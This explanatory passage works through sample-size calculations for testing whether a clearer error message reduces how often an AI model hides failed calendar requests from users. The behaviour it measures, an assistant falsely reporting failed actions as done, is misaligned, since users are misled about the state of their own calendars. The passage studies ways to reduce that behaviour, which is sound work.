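An experiment can be small if engineers can trigger the fault deliberately. Suppose 3% of calendar requests fail and the assistant hides 20% of the failures. That gives false claims in 0.6% of requests, or 60 in 10,000, as in the log. The engineers could build a test calendar that always fails and compare the old error message with a clearer one. If the new message cuts the share of failures that the assistant hides from 20% to 10%, about 200 runs with each message would give them an 80% chance of detecting the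 difference at the usual 5% significance level.

They could then give the new message to a random half of real users to check that it also works outside the test. Most real requests succeed, so they would expect a drop only from 0.6% to 0.3%, and they would need about 7,800 calendar requests in each group to detect it.
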